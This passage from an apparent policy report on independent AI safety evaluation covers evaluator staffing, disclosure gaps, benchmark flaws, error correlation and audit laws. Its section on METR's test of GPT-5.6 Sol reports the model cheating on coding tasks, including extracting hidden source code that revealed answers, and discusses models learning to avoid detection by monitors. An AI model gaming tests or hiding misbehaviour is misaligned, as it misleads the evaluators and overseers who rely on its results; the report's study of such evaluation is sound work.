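Krell's objection is mainly about volume. He warned that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and that whatever they did not reach would go unexamined. The Hugging Face investigation supports his objection, since three people spent six days on site (18 person-days) studying a single incident. According to ITPro, California has sued OpenAI over what the state describes as 80 incidents showing loss of control. Investigating 80 incidents at the same rate would take six people a full working year, although most of the incidents were presumably smaller.

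Sampling solves only part of the problem. Finding no harm in 3,000 randomly chosen entries would suggest a rate of harm below 0.1 per cent, but a log of 1.2 million could still contain up to 1,200 harmful entries. Sampling is therefore better for finding common faults, such as a monitor that often fails, than for finding one disastrous act. AI agents can read everything, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that people still have to check their work. Charnock and colleagues propose involving several evaluation organisations, as OpenAI has done. This gives each team a manageable subject but may leave nobody with an overall view.

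Other critics object that the developer sets the terms. The best safeguard so far is an evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". An evaluator with this right can at least stop a company from presenting a narrow check as a general approval. Readers would learn that Apollo could not examine something, though not what it would have found. An evaluator can also refuse bad terms, but this gives it little leverage when the developer can turn to someone else. It has more leverage if several evaluators insist on the same minimum conditions.

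Evaluators may sympathise with a developer's staff before they start working on site. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and it has disclosed that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, as NPR reported. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several research projects before the pilot. Disclosing such ties helps readers but does not remove the evaluators' sympathy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that if rotation is impossible, the evaluation organisation's off-site staff should review the findings. This seems the most practical safeguard for a small field, and it would be stronger if the reviewers came from a different organisation with other funders.

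The safeguards do least to answer the objection that embedding evaluators reinforces a developer's idea of safety. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that evaluation on a company's terms gives independent testing a "narrow, developer-centered purpose", and that such testing should also serve the organisations that use AI and the wider public. Evaluators who spend months in a laboratory are likely to study the dangers its staff discuss. All three minimum subjects that Charnock and colleagues propose concern risks from developers' own use of AI. They chose these subjects deliberately and would widen the scope, for example to the protection of model weights or any future agreement to slow development, but the questions would still be about the developer.

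This narrow focus is reasonable for the few people who have such access, but it becomes a problem if embedding takes up most of the field's people and money. Six METR researchers at Anthropic cannot also study how a hospital or a benefits office uses the finished model. Other people could do that work without being embedded at a developer, but they would need their own funding and access to those institutions.

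## Judging what the published results support

Most people who rely on a safety test can judge it only from published information. *From Claim to Check*, an audit of 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model developers, found that readers could verify only 21 per cent of the claims directly from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and missing access to the context in which it ran. A claim that nobody can verify may still be true, but readers who accept it are relying on their trust in the developer.

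### Six kinds of information

*Audit Cards* reviews 25 earlier papers on evaluation and sorts what a report should disclose into six kinds of information. It then scores 20 reports that developers and outside bodies produced on frontier systems between 2023 and 2025. For each kind, a report gets 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for the minimum and 0 for none.

| Information | What readers need to know | Average score out of 2 |
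|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What they tested, for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | How the test worked and why its score bears on the danger | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Which version they could use, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, and on what terms | 0.15 |
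| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report an error | 1.10 |

Only seven reports gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave any about integrity. None covered either topic comprehensively. The three that covered integrity mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human scores for comparison, rather than the evaluators' own terms. Twelve reports covered the evaluators' expertise, but only three covered their background. No report described which changes to a model would make its findings obsolete.

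The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. A well-known name is also a poor guide to how much a report will disclose, since four Google DeepMind documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 across all the items scored. The sample is small and predates most of the arrangements in place in 2026, so current reports may be better.

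The researchers also interviewed ten people who design, run, write up or study evaluations. Several said people judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their earlier work. Policymakers tend to read the reports only for the main points because they lack time and technical knowledge, so they are unlikely to notice a missing paragraph about access. Official guidance has given them little help, since only eight of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for disclosure about integrity and two for disclosure about access.

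Benchmark scores usually come with even less context. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the wording of the instructions or the maximum length of an answer. Short labels can also omit important details. For example, they traced GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to a single outside source, which had reported accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that benchmark, MATH-500. The EvalEval Coalition's accompanying guide for officials, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, recommends treating a company's score on a safety benchmark as "a claim, not an audited fact".

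### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published a post about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The post covers several of the six kinds of information well. It identifies the evaluator and the versions tested, which were the final model and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. It lists the access OpenAI gave, including the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also explains that METR focused on what the model could do rather than on its aims. The post does not state how long the testing took, whether anyone outside the two organisations reviewed the work or whether OpenAI paid METR, though some readers will know that METR refuses payment for assessments.

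METR mainly measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

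METR therefore had to decide how to count these attempts, and METR published the result of each choice:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can produce different time horizons depending on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if METR discards the four cheating attempts. Because success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, the time horizon (the task length at which the model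 succeeds half the time) is below 40 hours by the first count, above it by the second and exactly 40 hours by the third.

The right way to count cheating attempts depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who needs honest work from the model should count them as failures. Someone worried about the model's capabilities should put less trust in the 11.3-hour figure, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A newspaper that reported only the first figure could truthfully say that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, but its readers would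 not know that the comparison depended on a scoring rule.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is therefore less independent of the developer than METR's own tests were. It may well be right, but it is best treated as an informed judgement.

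METR also found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, because monitoring that caught cheating and concealment would probably catch worse tendencies too. But a company can catch clumsy misbehaviour and still miss careful misbehaviour, which weakens this inference. METR recognised that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Both good and bad test behaviour can therefore have either a reassuring or an alarming explanation. METR said that choosing between these explanations requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testing before release does not traditionally include.

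### Who controls the text

METR begins its post by warning that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR gave the same warning in its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the condition was not unique to one awkward result.

METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review only for confidential material and would not approve conclusions about risk. It also said the review had not led it to change any conclusion or the tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's account is more believable because its reputation would suffer if the account proved false. Readers still can't tell how OpenAI would have used its right if the evaluation had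 gone badly.

The simplest remedy is to write the informal understanding into the contract. The developer would check the draft for secrets and could point out mistakes, while the evaluator would decide what the evidence means and approve the final wording. If they disagreed about whether a fact was secret, a third party with permission to see it could decide.

A developer has good reasons to ask for some cuts. A report should not include working attack instructions, unrepaired security faults, personal data or trade secrets. These can usually be removed without losing the finding. For example, a report might state that a model produced a working method for making a particular toxin in 7 of 50 attempts. Removing the toxin's name protects the public, whereas removing the whole sentence hides the result and protects the company. The report should also mark each cut and give the general reason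 for it, so that readers don't mistake a gap for a clean result.

A company that disputes a finding needs a way to answer it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes giving the company a fixed opportunity to reply after the evaluator has finished, either by correcting the fault or by explaining why it disagrees. The evaluator would test any correction and check whether it had broken something else, and a panel of other evaluators would examine technical disputes. Unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. This is much better than private editing, because readers can see both the finding and the company's objection.

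The same paper proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The company and an official oversight body would receive the full report. A business that uses the model would learn how it performs in that business's setting, but would not see the developer's trade secrets. Bodies that write standards would get anonymized results from many evaluations, and the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits. This could persuade developers to share more, but it gives the public the least evidence. It works only if the oversight body is competent and willing to act on what the public cannot see, and in most places no such body exists.

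### Why "insufficient evidence" must be an allowed finding

Suppose an evaluator plans to examine five safeguards, but the developer supplies records for only three, and those three safeguards work. If the evaluator can only report pass or fail, it will probably write that every safeguard it examined passed. The developer has then improved its result by withholding the other records. If the evaluator can also report that it could not assess two of the safeguards, the developer can no longer get an all-pass report by withholding records.

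*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends this for the same reason. It also recommends that evaluators record their questions, methods and requests for evidence before testing begins, and that they separate the results of planned tests from exploratory findings.

Public auditors already work in a similar way. GAO's *Report Content*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, requires a complete report to state what the auditors did not do and how restricted access to records limited them. Refusals and poor records also hinder audits of automated systems. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company for data about the system it used. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not give credible, complete and timely answers, which delayed later audits.

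Evaluators could also abuse a finding of "insufficient evidence". One who wants to keep a client may prefer it to "dangerous", and one who fears blame may use it for every hard question. A report should therefore explain what was missing, who could have supplied it and what result would have settled the matter. For instance, "no failures in 300 runs" is informative for ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent, but insufficient for ruling out one in a thousand.

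Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens after an inconclusive result. If a company is allowed to release its model after either a pass or an inconclusive test, it gains little by providing better evidence. A rule that kept extra safeguards in place until the company provided the missing evidence would give it a reason to cooperate.

### When several reports agree

Three clean reports are more reassuring than one if the three evaluators tend to make different mistakes. Their errors are correlated if they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they used the same questions, scoring software or information from the developer. Readers should expect some correlation in a field where methods spread through shared staff, guidance and datasets.

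Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect. Suppose n evaluators each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can complete, and their errors are typically the same size. Let r be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the variance of each estimate is σ², the variance of the average of all n is:

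σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent results:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This differs from the effective number of evaluators in a market, which depends on how much testing each one does. The correlations below are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI evaluators:

| Evaluators | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
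|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

Five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. Hiring fifteen more adds almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed one divided by the correlation, or about 1.7. Two evaluators with unrelated errors would be more useful than all twenty. A buyer with money for another test should therefore prioritize finding a different method over finding another team.

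The formula applies to averages. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability, the relevant figure is how often all the evaluators miss it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three evaluators each miss a dangerous ability 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

If half of each evaluator's misses have a common cause, such as a faulty dataset they all use, that cause makes all three miss the danger 15 per cent of the time. In the other 85 per cent of cases, each misses it independently with a probability of about 17.6 per cent, which keeps each one's total miss rate at 30 per cent. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³, or about 15 per cent.

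What this means for a reader also depends on how likely the danger seemed beforehand. The last column of the next table assumes that one model in five has the ability and that evaluators never raise a false alarm:

| How the misses occur | All three miss the danger | Chance of danger after three clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Half have a common cause | about 15% | 3.7% |
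| Always together | 30% | 7% |

A single clean report would also leave a 7 per cent chance of danger, so additional evaluators who always make the same errors as the first add no information. In the middle case, a hundred evaluators would still miss the danger 15 per cent of the time.

Neither calculation covers a danger that nobody thought to test for. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites Bogen and two colleagues, who warned that the ties between evaluators and developers' staff could produce an ideological "monoculture". If so, several evaluators' reports might agree with one another while all leaving out the same subject.

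For most benchmark results, readers have no second score for comparison. Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2 per cent of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their collection had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of groups. These differences show how much a published score can depend on choices the reader never sees, such as the length of answers or number of attempts allowed. They do not prove that anyone made a mistake.

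### One faulty benchmark, many wrong scores

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. In each one, a model has to fix a bug, and automated tests check whether the fix works. AI developers competed on it for a year and a half as a standard measure of coding ability.

OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark on 23 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

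These faults distort scores in opposite directions. About 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests, so a model that wrote a correct repair every time might score only about 84 per cent. A model that remembered the expected repair from its training could score higher with less skill. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so the true number of faulty ones may be larger. The 59.4 per cent rate cannot be applied to them, because OpenAI chose the 138 it audited from problems that models did badly on, where one would expect more unfair tests.

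Every company that ran the benchmark carefully and reported its results accurately would have repeated the same errors, so more reports would not have corrected them. Comparisons between models might still be partly valid if the test's faults affect all models equally. They are less likely to be valid if models have memorised the test, because memorisation depends on what each company put into its training data.

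OpenAI found the fault, even though AI developers have the most to gain from high scores. It knew the benchmark well because it had helped produce it in 2024, when software developers screened out problems they considered unfair. It also had the staff to examine 138 difficult problems in detail. OpenAI's conclusions should be checked because it competed on the benchmark too, and outsiders can check them because the problems are public. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, but this independently confirms OpenAI's finding only to the extent that Epoch inspected the problems itself instead of relying on OpenAI's audit.

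A popular benchmark can mislead people who never run it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how companies, customers, investors and a regulator respond to published scores. In the simulation, companies learned which investments raised their scores fastest, and investors sent more money to high scorers. Keeping the questions secret brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction for most benchmarks but widened the gap for a few. The simulated actors follow rules that the researchers chose, so these results are ideas for further study. They suggest that secrecy alone would not have made SWE-bench Verified a good test. Secrecy would have made memorisation less likely, but it would also have made the faulty tests much harder for outsiders to detect.

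### Method validity

The companies that ran SWE-bench Verified were competent, but the benchmark was still flawed. Method validity is the degree to which evidence shows that a test measures what its users claim it measures. It depends on how the test is used, so a set of programming problems might be valid for comparing coding assistants but not for predicting whether a model could run a research laboratory.

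*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that a method's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can assess and under which conditions, rather than on its popularity or who invented it. Regulators and scientists in other fields ask for such evidence before relying on a test. American drug regulators want data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. Nuclear regulators check whether computer models of reactor accidents match experimental results. Forensic scientists have reviewed the foundations of established examination methods because long use in court had not shown that all of them worked.

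As a first step in checking the practice networks used in hacking tests, researchers could test several models on them, then have security firms try the same models, with permission, against realistic copies of company systems. If the models that did best on the practice networks also did best on the copies, the scores would be useful for ranking models. Researchers would need further evidence to say what score makes a model dangerous, because real companies have staff who notice an intrusion and respond.

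Evaluators can also try a method on cases with known answers. Suppose researchers prepare 20 models with a hidden dangerous ability and mix them with 20 that lack it. If the test finds the ability in 14 of the first group and wrongly reports it in 2 of the second, its miss rate is 30 per cent and its false alarm rate is 10 per cent. A report that gave these rates would be far more useful than one that only called the test established.

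The same experiment could measure how correlated evaluators' errors are. If three evaluators each missed 6 of the 20 models independently, all three would miss the same model about once in every two experiments, on average. If half their misses had a common cause, they would all miss about three of the 20. If all three missed the same six, there would be little reason to pay for more than one of them. Artificially hidden abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, though, so the rates would be rough guides to performance on a real model.

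For some questions no validated method exists yet, and *Key Institutional Considerations* would require evaluators to disclose this. They could still publish exploratory work, as long as nobody presented it as proof that a model had met a standard. Demanding full validation before any testing would be a mistake in such a new field, because researchers need to use a method on real models to learn where it fails.

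### Repeating a test and changing the method

Replication can mean repeating someone's test exactly or testing the same claim in another way. What agreement shows depends on how much the second team changed:

| What the second team changes | What agreement makes less likely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the people running the test | A careless first run, a lucky result or an invented figure | The tasks, the scoring and the interpretation |
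| The questions, but not their type | Memorised answers or a few unusual questions | The whole type of task |
| The scoring of the same answers | A faulty or biased scorer | The tasks themselves |
| The type of test | A fault in either method | Assumptions or information common to both teams |

Exact replication is a sensible first step, and it takes little effort if the original report includes all the settings. If a second team cannot reproduce a result with the same model, questions and software, there is little point in discussing what the result means. But exact replication would not have exposed the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, because those tests would have rejected the same correct repairs every time.

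Agreement between two teams is more informative when they use different methods. If one team finds that a model does well on freshly written programming problems and another finds that it helps experienced programmers finish real work faster, a fault in the problems cannot easily explain both results. The teams may still share an error if the developer gave both of them a version of the model that differs from the released one.

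Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. A model might solve many isolated problems in one test and yet slow programmers down in another because they have to check its work. Both results could be correct, since the tests measure different things. Changing one part of a test at a time helps locate the cause. If new questions lower the score sharply, the model may have memorised the old ones. If human graders accept answers that the software rejected, the scoring is at fault.

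Repeating METR's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol exactly could show whether the model cheats as often the second time, but it would still leave three ways of counting the cheating. Fixing the faults the model exploited and rerunning the same tasks would be more useful. METR believes the instructions also affect how often models cheat, so evaluators could test different wordings separately. Another team could then design its own long tasks for the model and have experienced engineers judge the finished work. If that team's estimate was also close to 11 hours, METR's usual scoring rule would look reasonable for this model. If the estimate was several times higher, the cheating had probably hidden real ability.

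## Building testing capacity outside the developers

An outside team with its own testing method needs skilled people, computing power and access to the developer's systems. Governments have tried to provide these by setting up testing institutes and writing laws that encourage or require developers to use outside testers. Both approaches depend on a small pool of experts, many of whom trained at the developers.

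### Three government institutes

The British, American and European bodies do similar work with very different powers.

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right to see models, so it tests unreleased ones by agreement with their developers. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. In 2025 the institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading developer can pay a senior researcher.

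CAISI, the American institute, also relies on consent, and it started with much less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, less than METR received in contributions that year. It has also relied on a private company to run tests. In early 2025 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, announced that it would develop tests with the institute. Developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own. It may be right, but an institute gets less practice at testing when a contractor runs the tests. A few months later Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 per cent of Scale, one of the institute's main suppliers.

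The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and require access to it. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they are much less certain to cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

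The Office's expertise is more limited than its powers. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but only one of its several units dealt with safety. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but they would probably come from the organisations developers already use. A charity, not the Office, paid for Apart Research's task force on manipulation tests.

A government institute can still do things that a non-profit cannot. Its staff can hold security clearances and compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons. It may also get secret material more cheaply. The evaluation company that Axios interviewed about a harder hacking benchmark would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for unpublished software flaws. A state's security agencies may already know of such flaws, although they may not want to reveal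 them to a model running on a company's computers.

A publicly funded institute can keep operating after a dispute with a developer. But a British or American institute that published a harsh report could still lose access to the next model, just as METR could, and its government may cut its budget or change its priorities. Of the British, American and European bodies, only the European office can require access to a model, and it would need more qualified staff to use that power well.

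### Who must be tested, and by whom

Laws could make up for the institutes' limits by making developers use outside evaluators. In the autumn of 2026 the main rules and proposals were these:

| Rule | Who must be assessed | Who may do it | How often | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators | As part of a model's risk assessment, with two exceptions | August 2025 | Voluntary to sign |
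| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | A competent third party chosen by the developer | Every year | January 2028 | Law |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs designated by the state | No requirement | Criteria due by January 2028 | Law |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, for audits under state law | No requirement | January 2029 | Law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five approved bodies | No requirement | Pilot | Law |
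| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Every six months | Not in force | Bill in Congress |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | An external auditor | No enforceable schedule | September 2026 | Voluntary |

The European code comes closest to requiring outsiders to test the models themselves. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed. It is also exempt if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint one, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

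The second exception is sensible in a field with so few experts, but it could prolong the shortage. If a developer offers evaluators five days of access and insists on approving their report, and every good evaluator refuses, the developer may say that it could not find one. The AI Office could discourage this by asking who responded to the call and what terms the developer offered them.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, has no such exception. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. California and New York already required large developers to publish their safety practices, but not to have them audited.

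The text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to check whether the developer has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes the framework and sets its capability thresholds, so an auditor could find that a company had complied fully with a weak framework. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, but does not have to test whether a model can help with a weapon or break into a network.

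Some of the terms are strong. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Payment cannot depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer may pay for the audit. Accenture, for example, does not audit Anthropic's accounts but runs a joint business group with it. It is unclear whether such a partnership counts as a financial interest, and a court or the state's attorney general may eventually have to decide.

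The developer still chooses the auditor and can redact trade secrets and security information from the report. It sends the redacted version to the state, which makes it harder for officials to check whether the cuts were justified. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while the European Commission can impose fines of 3 per cent.

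### Laws that license evaluators but give them no clients

California will set standards for evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants will have to show technical expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess.

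The law explicitly makes engaging an IVO voluntary for developers and users of AI. Its main incentive is that an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case. Connecticut offers a similar benefit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that companies verified under the state's pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This may appeal to a hospital or bank that expects lawsuits, but it gives a frontier developer less reason to invite scrutiny of an internal model that the public has never used.

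From 1 January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will prohibit anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines controls necessary for compliance with state law, so a voluntary test of a model's abilities may well not be covered. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

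AB 1405 became weaker as it went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It still bans audits when a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, but this general ban is harder to enforce than a fixed period.

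Connecticut's pilot is part of a large consumer-protection bill that the governor signed on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The bill also regulates ticket resales, e-cigarette dealers and mould removal (legislative analysis, Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection will choose the AI evaluators. It has experience of licensing trades, but it will need specialist advice to judge whether an applicant can test an AI system. The people best able to give that advice may want to apply themselves.

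The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create much firmer demand for independent assessments. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would assess very large developers twice a year to check that they are reducing catastrophic risks. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also provide for audits every six months and would override some state AI laws. Illinois lets developers follow a federal regime instead of its own audit rule only if the federal regime also requires independent audits, but that condition would not protect the state's rule if Congress overrode it directly.

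Companies commit to less under the White House accord. The Associated Press reported on 29 September 2026, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the accord, so it may already have increased demand for evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company can leave just when an audit becomes inconvenient. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that self-regulation of this kind could devalue independent verification, because it lets companies choose and pay their own assessors.

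### How many evaluators a mandate would need

A law can create demand for evaluators on a fixed date, but training them takes time. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor signing its law and the first mandatory audits.

Suppose the law required six developers to undergo two assessments a year, each by six people for ten weeks. The figures are illustrative, and no law sets them:

6 developers × 2 assessments × 6 people × 10 weeks = 720 person-weeks

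If each evaluator works 45 weeks a year, this work would take 16 full-time people. That seems very few for an industry with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but the estimate assumes that every evaluator can do every job, has no conflicts of interest and moves from one assessment to the next without a gap.

More realistic assumptions raise the number quickly:

| Assumption | Evaluators needed |
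|---|---|
| Total hours only | 16 |
| Whole teams of six, each completing four assessments a year | 18 |
| Each person completes only three, leaving 15 weeks for new methods, training and writing | 24 |
| One extra specialist in each of six fields to cover recusals | 30 |
| A separate team repeats a quarter of the assessments | 36 |

The fourth row assumes that each team needs one specialist in each of six fields: biology, network security, deception by models, monitoring software, statistics and company procedures. If each person completes three assessments, four specialists per field can cover all 12. But if three of the four biologists once worked for one developer and own shares in another, they cannot assess either. Those two developers need four biology assessments a year, and the remaining biologist can do only three. The evaluators then need a fifth biologist, even though the other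 three have time to spare.

Recusals limit independent testing most when many evaluators have conflicts of interest with the same developers. Specialists with ties to different developers could exchange assignments, but many evaluators have worked for the same few companies. The total number of qualified people can therefore make the field look better prepared than it is.

Developers compete with one another and often release models close together. If all six wanted an assessment in the same ten weeks, they would need 36 evaluators at once, none with a conflict of interest involving their assigned company. A regulator might therefore have to schedule assessments in advance.

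Thirty-six evaluators would cost about $11 million a year, assuming $300,000 each, including overheads but not computing power. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that administering an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That scheme would have covered auditors of all kinds of AI, so the two costs are for different things, but the comparison suggests that money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to assessing six developers.

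The obstacle is finding five people in each field who are qualified and free to do the work. Many qualified people already test models for METR, Apollo or a government. A new law would add capacity if secure demand persuaded people to leave developers, or brought in biologists and security testers who had never worked on AI, but not if it only moved existing testers between employers. Steady contracts would help recruit both groups, because few people will give up a good job for an evaluator that may have no work next year.

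A law that covered ordinary uses of AI would need far more people. If a state required checks on 1,000 uses a year in hiring, benefits or medicine, and each took two people three weeks, the checks would take 6,000 person-weeks, a year's work for about 133 full-time evaluators. Not all of them would need to understand frontier models. *Key Institutional Considerations* calls for teams that know the setting where a system is used and include people from the affected community. Training a nurse or an employment lawyer to help evaluate a product may be easier than training another specialist in deceptive models, and it would bring in people with few ties to developers.

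### What happened in financial auditing

Supporters of mandatory evaluation often point to financial auditing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that before the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check companies' financial claims. Common accounting principles, licences and rules on independence gradually gave outside auditors a recognised role.

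Auditing was already an established profession when the securities laws enlarged it. New York had licensed certified public accountants since 1896, and accountants agreed on much of what an audit involved. AI evaluators have no comparable body of practice. Financial auditors also examine a fixed set of books for a fixed period, while an AI model may change before the evaluation report appears. Legislators can copy auditing's independence rules and licences more easily than its technical methods.

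The history also shows that good oversight can take decades to establish. Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies only in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. By then, companies had been required to buy audits for nearly seventy years.

Large companies have few auditors to choose from, despite the demand for audits. In the 1980s eight large international firms dominated the market. After mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, four remained. Britain's competition authority found in 2019 that these four carried out 97 per cent of the audits of the country's 350 largest listed companies. Large clients want auditors with offices in many countries, a famous name and enough money to pay if something goes wrong, and few small firms have all three.

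Concentration also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. If one of the four firms already audits a company and two others sell it advice that would disqualify them from auditing it, only one is left to take over. The company can then hardly threaten to change auditors. A regulator may also hesitate to shut down a bad firm because only three would remain.

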